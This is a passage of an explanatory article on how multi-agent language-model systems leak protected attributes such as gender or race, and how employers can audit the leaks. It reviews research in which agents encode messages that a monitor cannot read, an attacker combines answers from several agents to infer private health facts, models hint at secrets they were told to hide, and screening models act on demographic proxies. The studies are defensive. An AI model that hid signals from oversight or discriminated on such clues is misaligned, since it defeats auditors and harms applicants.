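Both ceilings fail if two agents share an input that helps them decode each other's messages. Suppose the first agent scrambles a secret bit with a random key that the second agent also has. The scrambled message reveals nothing by itself, so the first agent's measured leak is zero. The second agent unscrambles the message and outputs the secret. Its measured leak is also zero because the secret was not its own, yet the final output reveals a full bit. Asif and Amiri do not state a condition that excludes this case, although a step in their proof requires one.

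Proxies in a later agent's inputs cause a more ordinary problem. If the last agent's public input Dₙ contains clues to the earlier secrets, the ceiling rises by up to

I(Dₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁ | Oₙ₋₁, Sₙ),

which is what the new input reveals about those secrets beyond what the previous message did. Suppose the employer has held the summary to 0.1 bits about gender, but the screening agent also reads the applicant's portfolio website. If the website nearly always makes gender clear, the score could reveal almost a full bit. The limit on the summary would still hold, but it would protect very little.

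The hiring example also differs from the model because the agents are all trying to protect the same fact. If every agent's limit applies to the applicant's gender, the last agent's limit already caps what the final output reveals about it, so the limits don't need to be added together. The employer can directly measure what that output reveals.

### Training agents to reveal less

Asif and Amiri also trained agents to stay within such limits. A second network receives pairs of an agent's output and a secret, some genuine and some shuffled, and learns to distinguish the genuine pairs from the shuffled ones. The better it does, the higher the estimated mutual information between output and secret. Training penalises the agent for a high estimate as well as for wrong answers. The estimate is a lower bound, so if the second network distinguishes the pairs poorly, the estimate can be low even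 when the output still reveals the secret.

They tested chains of two to five agents on medical exam questions, financial questions and a set of privacy scenarios. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on the medical questions:

| Measure | Two agents: ordinary | Two agents: with penalty | Five agents: ordinary | Five agents: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated leak per agent | 0.49 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
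| Attacker failed to infer the secret | 42% | 81% | 21% | 70% |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 95% | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The penalty greatly reduced what the attacker could infer and lowered the share of correct answers by six percentage points. But the secrets in the medical and financial tests were things like private prompts and internal routing states, so the results provide little evidence on whether training could hide a person's gender, which a useful answer may depend on. The method also requires retraining the agents, so an employer that rents a commercial model could not use it.

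The rise from 0.49 to 1.05 shows that agents in longer chains were worse at keeping their own secrets. Asif and Amiri see it as confirmation that leakage grows along the chain, but the figure averages how much each agent revealed about its own secret, which is an input to the theorem. A test of the theorem would have to measure what the final output revealed about all the secrets together and compare that with the individual leaks.

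### When every agent can read the original secret

Longer chains can also be riskier because in many systems the agents all write to a shared context, and each one reads everything written before it. A password that one agent retrieves stays available to every later agent, and any of them might copy it into its output.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, describe this risk with a simple formula. If later agents copy the secret with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and they do so independently, the probability that at least one copies it is

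P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If each agent has a 10% chance of leaking the password, the chance that at least one leaks it is 27% with three agents and 65% with ten. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the shared context contains the whole password from the start, so extra agents create more chances for a leak without adding information about the password.

Tapwal and colleagues argue that the formula underestimates the risk, because when one agent copies the password, it appears in the context again and later copying becomes more likely. But those later copies can only follow a first leak, so they cannot raise the chance of at least one leak. If the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, the true risk is lower than the formula predicts. Three agents that all copied the password in the same 10% of tasks would leak it in 10% of tasks, not 27%. Adding agents still cannot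 lower the risk.

In one experiment, four agents running small open models shared a context while working on 2,000 software tasks. With no defence, at least one password or similar credential leaked in 71.2% of tasks. The rate was 70.4% when the prompts put little pressure on the agents to disclose information and 73.5% when they put a lot, so most of the leakage did not depend on an aggressive attacker.

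PRISM, a defence against credential leaks, monitors a model's output as it is generated. When a model copies a password, it assigns unusually high probability to each next piece of text, and PRISM combines this signal with others, such as text that looks like a credential. With PRISM running, no complete credential leaked in the test, while the best alternative had leaks in 15% of tasks. Because PRISM looks for copying, it also worked well when credentials appeared in altered forms. Inserting a space after every four characters cut its detection rate only from 100% to 95.9%, while one popular scanner's rate fell from 98.6% to 4.1%.

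This approach does little against a leak of gender, because a summary can reveal gender without copying any particular string. Tapwal and colleagues say that paraphrase may weaken their signals. Their formula is more useful as a reason to give each agent a separate message instead of a shared context. If the screening agent reads only the summary, it cannot copy anything the intake agent left out.

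### Answers that are revealing only in combination

A limit on each message separately can miss the leak entirely. An example is the intake agent that repeats its greeting for women and switches it for men. The chain rule shows where the leak is:

I(M₁,M₂;S) = I(M₁;S) + I(M₂;S | M₁) = 0 + 1.

The limit therefore has to apply to what the second message reveals to someone who has read the first. Messages can reveal more together than separately even when the agents share no secret code. For example, one agent might report that an applicant's absence had reason code B, and another might tell anyone who asks that code B means maternity leave.

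*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tested such cases by dividing records among agents so that none had enough to infer the secret. In one example, one agent knows which customer has which ID, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who asks all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and so may be worried about his heart. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for its questions, so the test measured only whether the agents would stop the attack.

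Two of the three models tested produced the low blocking rates mentioned earlier for agents that only reasoned step by step. The third, GPT-5, blocked 70.5% of the attacks with the same basic prompt. When the researchers also gave it a list of sensitive combinations and the history of earlier questions, it blocked 92.1%. The same information did not help Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, which blocked 31.1% without it and 29.8% with it. A record of what the receiver already knows is therefore not enough if the model cannot work out what the pieces imply.

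Stronger defences also blocked harmless requests. Agents that considered what the attacker might be trying to learn stopped 89% to 97% of attacks, but only 53% to 62% of harmless tasks succeeded. When agents pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they stopped 86% to 90% of attacks, while 66% to 70% of harmless tasks succeeded. GPT-5 achieved about as good a balance with the list and the history, without pooling.

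### Erasing an attribute from a model's representation

A developer can also try to remove the attribute from the numbers a model uses to represent text, instead of limiting the message. This is called concept erasure. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained a text classifier against an adversary, a second network trained to predict a demographic attribute of the author from the classifier's internal representation. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. But a new classifier trained on the same representations predicted the attribute substantially better than chance, which showed that the information was still there even though the original adversary could no longer use it.

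Later methods aimed to stop any linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, from predicting the attribute. INLP (2020) trains one of these classifiers, deletes the direction in the data that it relied on, and repeats the process. LEACE (2023) removes the linear signal in a single calculation. Both normally need training data labeled with each person's attribute.

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (June 2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement. They aimed to predict whether answers on four question-and-answer sites were helpful, without treating groups of authors differently. They compared the representation of each answer with that of its author's self-description, found the 50 directions in which the two varied together most, and removed those directions from the answers' representations. On Stack Overflow, the accuracy gap between authors from different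 countries fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.0, and overall accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. An earlier method that used country labels reduced the gap to 3.4 points.

The results for gender were much weaker. The gap fell from 11.6 to 10.4 points on one site and rose from 0.3 to 1.5 on Stack Overflow, where there was almost no gap to begin with. These figures measure how one linear classifier treated different groups after the erasure, but a need-to-know rule depends on whether another model could still recover the authors' gender or country. Erasure also works on numbers inside a model, so it cannot remove a clue from a summary an agent has already written.

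### Why a failed guess does not prove absence

If a classifier can guess gender correctly from the summaries, they contain information about gender. By the data-processing inequality, a summary reveals at least as much about gender as any guess computed from it. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that is right 90% of the time for each shows that the summaries reveal at least 0.53 bits about gender, whatever kind of classifier it is.

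Messages may still reveal an attribute that a classifier fails to predict from them. Suppose an auditor trains a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict gender from the two greetings. Neither greeting is more common for women, so the regression gives both a weight of zero and is right half the time. But a rule that checks whether the greetings match is right every time. Shao and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, noting that two variables can have zero covariance even when one depends on the other.

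A more powerful classifier would find this pattern, but it could still miss others. If it is right on exactly half of 500 test summaries, its true success rate could easily be 54% because of chance variation. Rare clues barely change the average success rate. The receiver may also have information that the auditor's classifier lacks, such as which colleges admit only women or what another agent said earlier.

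An employer should try several attacks and treat the largest leak found as a lower bound on the true leak. An upper bound has to come from the design, for example from a message format with few possible values. Tests that try to reconstruct private facts from the recorded traffic between agents also give only a lower bound.

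## Does an agent's wording give away what it was told to keep back?

A classifier that guesses gender correctly from the summaries could be relying on proxies carried over from the application or on causal leaks, where knowing the applicant's gender changed the intake agent's wording. Its accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between them. To isolate the causal leaks, researchers give a model the same application under men's and women's names and look for systematic differences in its output. Such differences would violate noninterference, the requirement that the withheld information not affect the output.

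### German résumés with the names removed

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on résumés that language models wrote in German. They started with 30 anonymous questionnaires that people had filled in for a job-matching service. The questionnaires covered skills, experience and preferences but not gender or ethnicity. The researchers paired each questionnaire with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for each pairing.

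The researchers then cleaned the résumés. They deleted the personal details and removed the name wherever else it appeared. Because German job titles often show gender, they also changed "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater", and replaced both "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (a male and a female specialist) with "Fach-mann/-frau". They trained a logistic regression to predict the gender of the missing name from how often each word appeared, and tested it on profiles not used in training. The bits in the table are lower bounds, calculated from the accuracies with the formula given earlier.

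| Model | Gender guessed correctly | Information about gender, at least | German or Turkish name guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.33 bits | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.46 bits | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.09 bits | 50.0% |

The classifier needed only a few words, about five on average for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini. "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, predicted a woman's name for all three models in all 30 repetitions of the test. "Fach-mann/-frau" predicted a man's name in GPT-4o-mini's résumés, and "Profi" (a professional) did so in Gemini's.

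GPT-4o-mini apparently tended to write "Fachmann" for men and "Fachkraft" for women. Merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" hid the gendered ending but not the choice of "Fachkraft" instead. An employer could hide that too by merging all three words, but would have to find every such pair for every model. Leininger and colleagues recommend a similar step but don't test how much of the leak it would remove.

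The researchers counted words associated with ambition and assertiveness, and words associated with warmth and cooperation, and found no consistent differences between men's and women's résumés. An inspector checking for stereotyped phrases such as "warm and supportive colleague" would probably have missed the problem.

The near-chance results for ethnicity make the gender result more credible, because they show that the method doesn't find a difference everywhere. They are weaker evidence that the wording hides ethnicity, because the researchers set up the classifier to ignore weak signals. For GPT-4o-mini, it kept fewer than two words on average, most often "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), which came mainly from phrases such as "Türkisch (Muttersprache)". A résumé with that phrase comes close to stating the applicant's background, even if such résumés are too rare to raise the average accuracy.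 German job titles also mark gender but not ethnicity, which may partly explain the difference between the two results.

The study had only 30 profiles, so each test relied on six, and the 30 repetitions reshuffled the same people. The same 40 names also appeared in training and testing, so the classifier could have learned what a model writes for particular names. This seems unlikely to explain much, since a classifier that uses five words can hardly memorise 40 names. The study is good evidence that these models chose some words by gender, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other occupations or prompts. The prompt also asked the models to invent realistic details where information was missing, which gave them more freedom than an intake agent would have, and it did not ask them to conceal gender.

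### English summaries of the same résumé

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested something closer to the intake agent. Four models from 2024 summarised 1,073 artificial English résumés for matching job advertisements. Each résumé appeared with eight names, one for each combination of gender and four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The instructions told the models to call the applicant "they" and leave out sensitive attributes. The models nearly always complied, omitting the first name from 99.6% of the summaries and gendered pronouns from all of them.

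Across 928,568 summaries, the applicant's name made almost no difference on average. It changed the mean length by less than one word and the mean tone by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger differences appeared in a minority of cases, mostly in the last of the four sentences, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job. For one chief executive candidate, Llama 3.1 wrote "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and "staff management" when it was a Black man's. A classifier that scores how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

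To see how common such differences were, the researchers ran each summary twice with the same name and set a threshold that the difference between the two runs exceeded only 5% of the time. For the most affected pair of groups, changing the name produced a difference above that threshold in about 10% of cases with Gemma 2, 9% with Llama, 7.5% with Qwen 2.5 and 5.3% with GPT-4o-mini. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was barely above the 5% for rerunning with the same name.

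Even the larger figures may overstate the effect of race and gender. The models ran on settings that make reruns nearly identical, so any change to the prompt might alter the text more than a rerun does. Nghiem and colleagues point out that names from the same racial group caused fewer large changes than names from different groups, but those names also shared a surname, so less of the prompt changed. Swapping two names of the same race and gender would have shown whether the differences came from race and gender or from changing the prompt at all. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name made a large difference, a rerun with the same name did too.

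The changes also went in both directions about equally often. If women's summaries sound assertive as often as men's, a screening agent that reads only the summary can't guess gender from assertiveness, even though the name influenced the wording. "Fachkraft" is different because the models consistently used it more often for women. Nghiem and colleagues measured framing and tone, so they could have missed a consistent choice between synonyms like this one.

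The researchers then gave a second model 5,000 sets of eight applications for the same job and had it score each application out of ten. This table shows the results for summaries written by Gemma. A "large gap" means that the highest and lowest scores for the eight names differed by at least two points. A "reversal" is a pair of names for which one version scored at least six and the other scored below six.

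| What the second model read | GPT-4o-mini: large gap | GPT-4o-mini: reversals | Gemma: large gap | Gemma: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The résumé, with the name | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessing sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Scores based on the assessing sentence alone were much less stable than scores based on the résumés, but scores based on whole summaries were about as stable. When GPT-4o-mini read the résumés directly, average scores differed slightly but consistently between groups, with Black and Hispanic women scoring highest and White and Asian men lowest. With whole summaries, these differences were no longer detectable.

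An applicant's score can still fall below the cutoff because of a name. Nghiem and colleagues call such outcomes arbitrary and warn that an audit of group averages would miss them. But some of the reversals would presumably have happened on a rerun with the same name.

Other English studies show that the direction and size of the differences depend on the model and prompt. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared models' summaries of 617 real care records from London, each in a male and a female version. An early Gemma model emphasised men's physical and mental health more than women's and described men's needs more directly. Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

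*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared essays that a model wrote from biographies of men and women. With a neutral prompt, 61.0% of the sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women presented the person as active and in charge. With a deliberately biased prompt, the figures were 63.1% for men and 28.8% for women.

### Telling the agent to keep a secret

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether a clear instruction prevents causal leaks. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and had it write a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had a given secret. Guessing would be right half the time.

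No story contained the secret word, but the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models tested. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stories, the guesser was right 78% of the time, and removing the instruction to keep the word secret made no difference. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image associated with the word, led most models to overcompensate. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a road. The guesser now picked the right story only 25% of the time for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. Someone who knew about this habit could pick the other story and be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. An intake agent told to avoid any hint that an applicant is a woman might likewise describe women in unusually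 masculine terms.

How much a model leaks depends on how much freedom the task gives it. Short jokes leaked nothing because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Of the five models tested on five-paragraph essays, only one clearly leaked the secret. A job summary is probably more like the essays than the stories, and it is harder to build a plot around gender than around a violin. The story results therefore show that instructions to withhold information can fail, but not how often they would fail in hiring.

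Irrelevant information can influence a model's writing even when it has not been told to withhold anything. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, told nine models that Henry liked koalas and asked about Michael's favourite food. Their answers were closer in meaning to koalas than when the sentence about Henry was left out. An intake agent that handles many applications in one session might let one applicant's details affect another's summary, which is a further reason to start a new agent for each applicant.

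Fixed searches for the secret can miss this kind of influence. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that routine text from Claude Opus 4.6 revealed which personal memories were in its context, including some that a judge missed when checking the text for mentions of them.

The résumé and summary experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the secret-word experiments used models no newer than early 2026, so they cannot show how much the models of late 2026 leak. But they give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. In two model families that Holtzman and West tested at several sizes, the smallest models leaked little or nothing and the largest were readable more than 80% of the time. Leininger and colleagues found no clear trend across three sizes of Qwen.

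### Withholding the attribute or redacting the message

The employer can remove gender from the application before the intake agent reads it, or from the summary afterwards. The German study shows the weakness of removing it afterwards, because the models had chosen between "Fachkraft" and its alternatives before the researchers removed the names. If the models had never received a name, the prompts for men and women would have been identical, and a classifier could have done better than chance only by luck.

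Deleting suspicious words may not solve the problem either. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes classifiers that guessed applicants' gender from English letters with 63% accuracy after researchers made every name and pronoun female. Removing the words that the classifiers relied on most lowered this only to 60%. The letters described different applicants, so some clues may have been facts about the applicants rather than choices of wording. If the letters weren't evenly divided between men and women, 60% may also be less impressive than it sounds.

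In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared withholding information from a model with telling the model to disregard it. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how far each answer moved from the answer the same model gave when it wasn't told race or gender. They measured these shifts in the logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides those odds by about 47.

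| What the model received | Qwen 2.5 7B: average shift | GPT-4.1: average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full text, then a redacted version to use instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |
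| Only the redacted version | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero by design because it is the standard of comparison. The instructions reduced some groups' average advantages but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Showing the model a redacted version did not help with this while the original was still in its context. The model was making decisions rather than writing summaries, but an intake agent would have the same difficulty writing as if it had not read the gender field.

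Withholding information works only if the redaction is complete. When Christian and Mazor let the models write redacted prompts for a fresh copy of themselves, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the prompts, depending on the instruction, and Qwen left them in 65% to 78%.

### When the sender can do without the attribute

An agent that summarises job applications rarely needs to know anyone's gender, so placeholders like those *BodhiPromptShield* uses can replace names that might reveal it. Leininger and colleagues similarly suggest that applicants who use a model to write their résumés leave their names out of the prompt.

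Gender is harder to remove from reference letters and employment histories, particularly in German, where a woman's past job titles may nearly all be feminine. These documents have to be neutralised before the intake agent reads them. A program that replaces words by fixed rules may miss some, but it does not adapt its phrasing to the applicant. A language model that rewrites the letter also reads the applicant's gender, so its wording could reveal it, just as the intake agent's could. The employer can test a rule-based program by giving it a male and a female version of the same letter. If the two outputs are identical, the intake agent cannot tell them apart.

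Sometimes the sending agent needs to know an attribute such as the patient's sex. Rickman excluded care records mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation. An agent summarising such a record for a nurse may need to know the patient's sex, but an agent arranging transport usually does not. The employer or care service could therefore give the two jobs to separate agents.

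If an agent must know an attribute and also write to a receiver that should not know it, messages with less room for variation are safer. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested small open models in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* and found that secrecy instructions reduced leaks of secret numbers but did not end them, while output with little room for variation leaked nothing.

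Nghiem and colleagues suggest separating the facts in a summary from the assessment of the applicant. Reporting only facts would give the intake agent fewer chances to praise men and women differently, but its wording could still vary with the applicant's name. In all four of their models, changing the name reduced word overlap in the third factual sentence at least as much as in the assessing sentence. An employer that relies on factual summaries should still swap the names on a few hundred applications and train a classifier on the resulting summaries, keeping some names and some applications out of the training data.

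## Can the receiving agent infer the attribute, and does it act on it?

Even if the intake agent never sees the applicant's name or gender, its summary describes her career, and parts of her career suggest her gender. How much this matters depends on the screening agent. Researchers test models in this role in two ways. They ask the model to guess the attribute, which measures recoverability, or they change a clue to the attribute and check whether the decision changes. One result doesn't determine the other, because a model can infer gender without using it, or use a proxy for gender without inferring it.

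### Guessing identity from a résumé

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, ran both kinds of test on résumés for jobs in Singapore. They had a language model write a résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements, with no name and nothing to suggest ethnicity or gender. They then made 40 versions of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, and male or female. One of the Chinese men, for example, spoke Mandarin, led a robotics club and built his own computers.

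Models inferred ethnicity from the clues with an F1 of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with an F1 of 0.911 to 0.980. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds, and a perfect score is 1. In a check with the same clues, 32 volunteers scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

The researchers then removed the clues step by step. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

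| Clues left in the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity, but gender became clear only from several weaker clues combined, much as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

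The table does not show whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the languages, because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last and so did not test the other clues without them. Chen and Xiao (2026) did this in *Beyond the Name*. They made 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background about 76% of the time.

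The models' success at inferring the attribute depended on how obvious the clues were. With explicit clues, every model was always right. With the faintest clues, the models' success rates ranged from 9% to 69%. An employer who tested a screening agent only with explicit clues would therefore learn little about how it compares with other models. A short summary of a real application probably contains mostly faint clues.

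Models can also guess wrongly by following stereotypes. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes a model that inferred people's gender from their conversations with a chatbot, after researchers removed everything the users had said about themselves. The model treated questions about Linux, software engineering and finance as signs that the user was a man, and misclassified 165 of 360 women as men. A screening agent might make the same mistake about a woman applying to be a project engineer. If it penalised applicants it thought were women, it would not penalise her, but it would penalise any men it mistook for women.

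### Do the clues change hiring decisions?

Tan and colleagues tested the effect on the decisions of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model compared each version of the résumé with the original, which had no section on languages and interests, and chose the better applicant or declared a tie. The table shows the average win rate against the original, counting a tie as half a win.

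| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly women | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every group beat the original more than half the time, so adding the extra section seems to have helped regardless of its content. The differences between groups, which ranged from 3.5 to 6.9 percentage points, are the evidence of unequal treatment. The models also ranked the groups in broadly the same order.

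In the other test, models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The rates for the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Résumés suggesting men ranked above those suggesting women in all four ethnic groups. This measure magnifies small differences, because a résumé scored one point lower can miss the top score.

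Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce bias, so employers shouldn't rely on it for that. With a short explanation, the average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. But about as many models improved as got worse, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence that explanations increase bias is weak.

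### Are the clues relevant to the job?

A screening agent could favour a robotics club because it suggests technical skill, without considering who usually joins one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the order of the groups was similar in all three types of occupation, including those where robotics would hardly matter.

The researchers also gave four models résumés that differed from the original only in the languages listed. The Chinese version did best with all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. The number of languages does not explain the Chinese version's lead, since the Caucasian version usually listed more. But Mandarin could be useful in a Singapore office even when the advertisement does not ask for it, so the test does not completely rule out job relevance as an explanation.

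The researchers also deliberately chose stereotyped clues and put several in each résumé. They say the gaps measure how vulnerable models are to obvious clues, and warn that models may treat real applicants with subtler clues differently.

Chen and Xiao found that models could often identify an applicant's background, but that it had almost no effect on the scores they gave. Compared with the Anglo versions, any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Their shortlisting test was inconclusive because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

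They also showed how an audit can create the appearance of bias. When models had to choose one of two résumés, they strongly favoured whichever came first, and the selection rates looked like severe discrimination. When models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so this does not explain the gaps they found.

The two studies used different models, clues and countries, and their results may be compatible. A tiny difference in average scores can still decide who ranks first when many applicants have nearly the same score. That difference would matter less to an employer that interviews everyone above a low cutoff than to one that interviews only the top scorer.

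### What changes when the name is visible

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) studied résumés that openly showed the applicant's identity. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, pronouns and affiliations, and described men and women in stereotyped terms, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for each applicant, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert.

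In both roles, every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences between racial groups were much less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons showed a significant difference for GPT-3.5, but none did for Llama.

A further experiment with 300 résumés separated the effect of the name line, meaning the name, title and pronouns, from that of the descriptions. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate in the recruiter role:

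| Model | Man's name line instead of a woman's | Male-coded descriptions instead of female-coded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

In the senior role, the name line had a significant effect only for Llama, while the descriptions mattered for all four models. Hiding the name line would therefore have removed only part of the gap. If an intake agent had called the women empathetic and the men decisive, the receiving model could have valued the women less without inferring anyone's gender. Some descriptions, such as "business leader", might also have suggested experience, so their effect may be only partly a response to gender.

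Other audits with visible names disagree about who benefits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of applications each. Only one model favoured White-sounding names. Others favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and those models also tended to favour women's names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias when models matched résumés to a clear job description, but there were exceptions for individual résumés. For instance, Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

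An employer therefore cannot assume that a model is biased, or that it is biased in the same direction as human recruiters have been. The employer has to test the model it uses on the kind of job it is filling.

### Mortgage decisions and the reasons given

A model may also treat people differently in the reasons it gives for a decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined both decisions and reasons using real US mortgage applications from 2023. It took applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and paired each with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Four small models then assessed each application twice, once with each neighbourhood's figures, while the applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

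The prompt never gave the applicant's race, but it stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, so the models did not have to infer anything about the neighbourhood. The audit tested whether they would act on a proxy they were given, as in the earlier redlining example.

Across 8,373 pairs, three of the four models clearly denied more applications when they saw the minority neighbourhood. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0% with the White one. The researchers also tried instructions against bias. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

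| Model | No special instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but no instruction worked for every model. A more general instruction to be fair and follow anti-discrimination law widened Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

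Mistral's decisions seemed almost even-handed, but the reasons it gave for denials differed by neighbourhood. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons for a denial. When Mistral denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the original neighbourhood and 2.56 with the White one. It chose "Other" in 51.3% of these denials with the original neighbourhood and 7.7% with the White one.

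Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history. The instructions against bias also made the models more likely to give "Other" as a reason, specifically for minority neighbourhoods. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons, and "Other" tells an applicant little they can use.

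These results may not apply to lenders' systems. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the prompts omitted credit scores and savings, which may have increased the neighbourhood's influence on the decisions. The researchers also used a chat format that three of the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. The denial gaps are not directly comparable with the salary gaps that Keita and colleagues found, because the tasks and models were different.

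A need-to-know rule could easily have withheld the percentage of minority residents. If the model had received only an address, it would have had to infer the neighbourhood's racial makeup, and the audit did not test whether it would.

### Race in clinical notes and vital signs

In medicine, the receiver may need the same information that reveals a patient's race. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied nursing notes for nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at two US hospitals. After deleting words that stated race, they trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. The best reached an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

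Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others may have reflected differences in care. For example, words such as "reddened" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race only lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.73. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* (Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm, 2024) found a similar pattern in children's records, where sleep-related words alone predicted race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72.

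Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess race from ten of the notes. The doctors were right only 54% of the time, so a doctor checking a model's work might not notice which words revealed race. This does not show that doctors are worse than the model, because the researchers deliberately chose the notes so that the model had got only four of the ten right.

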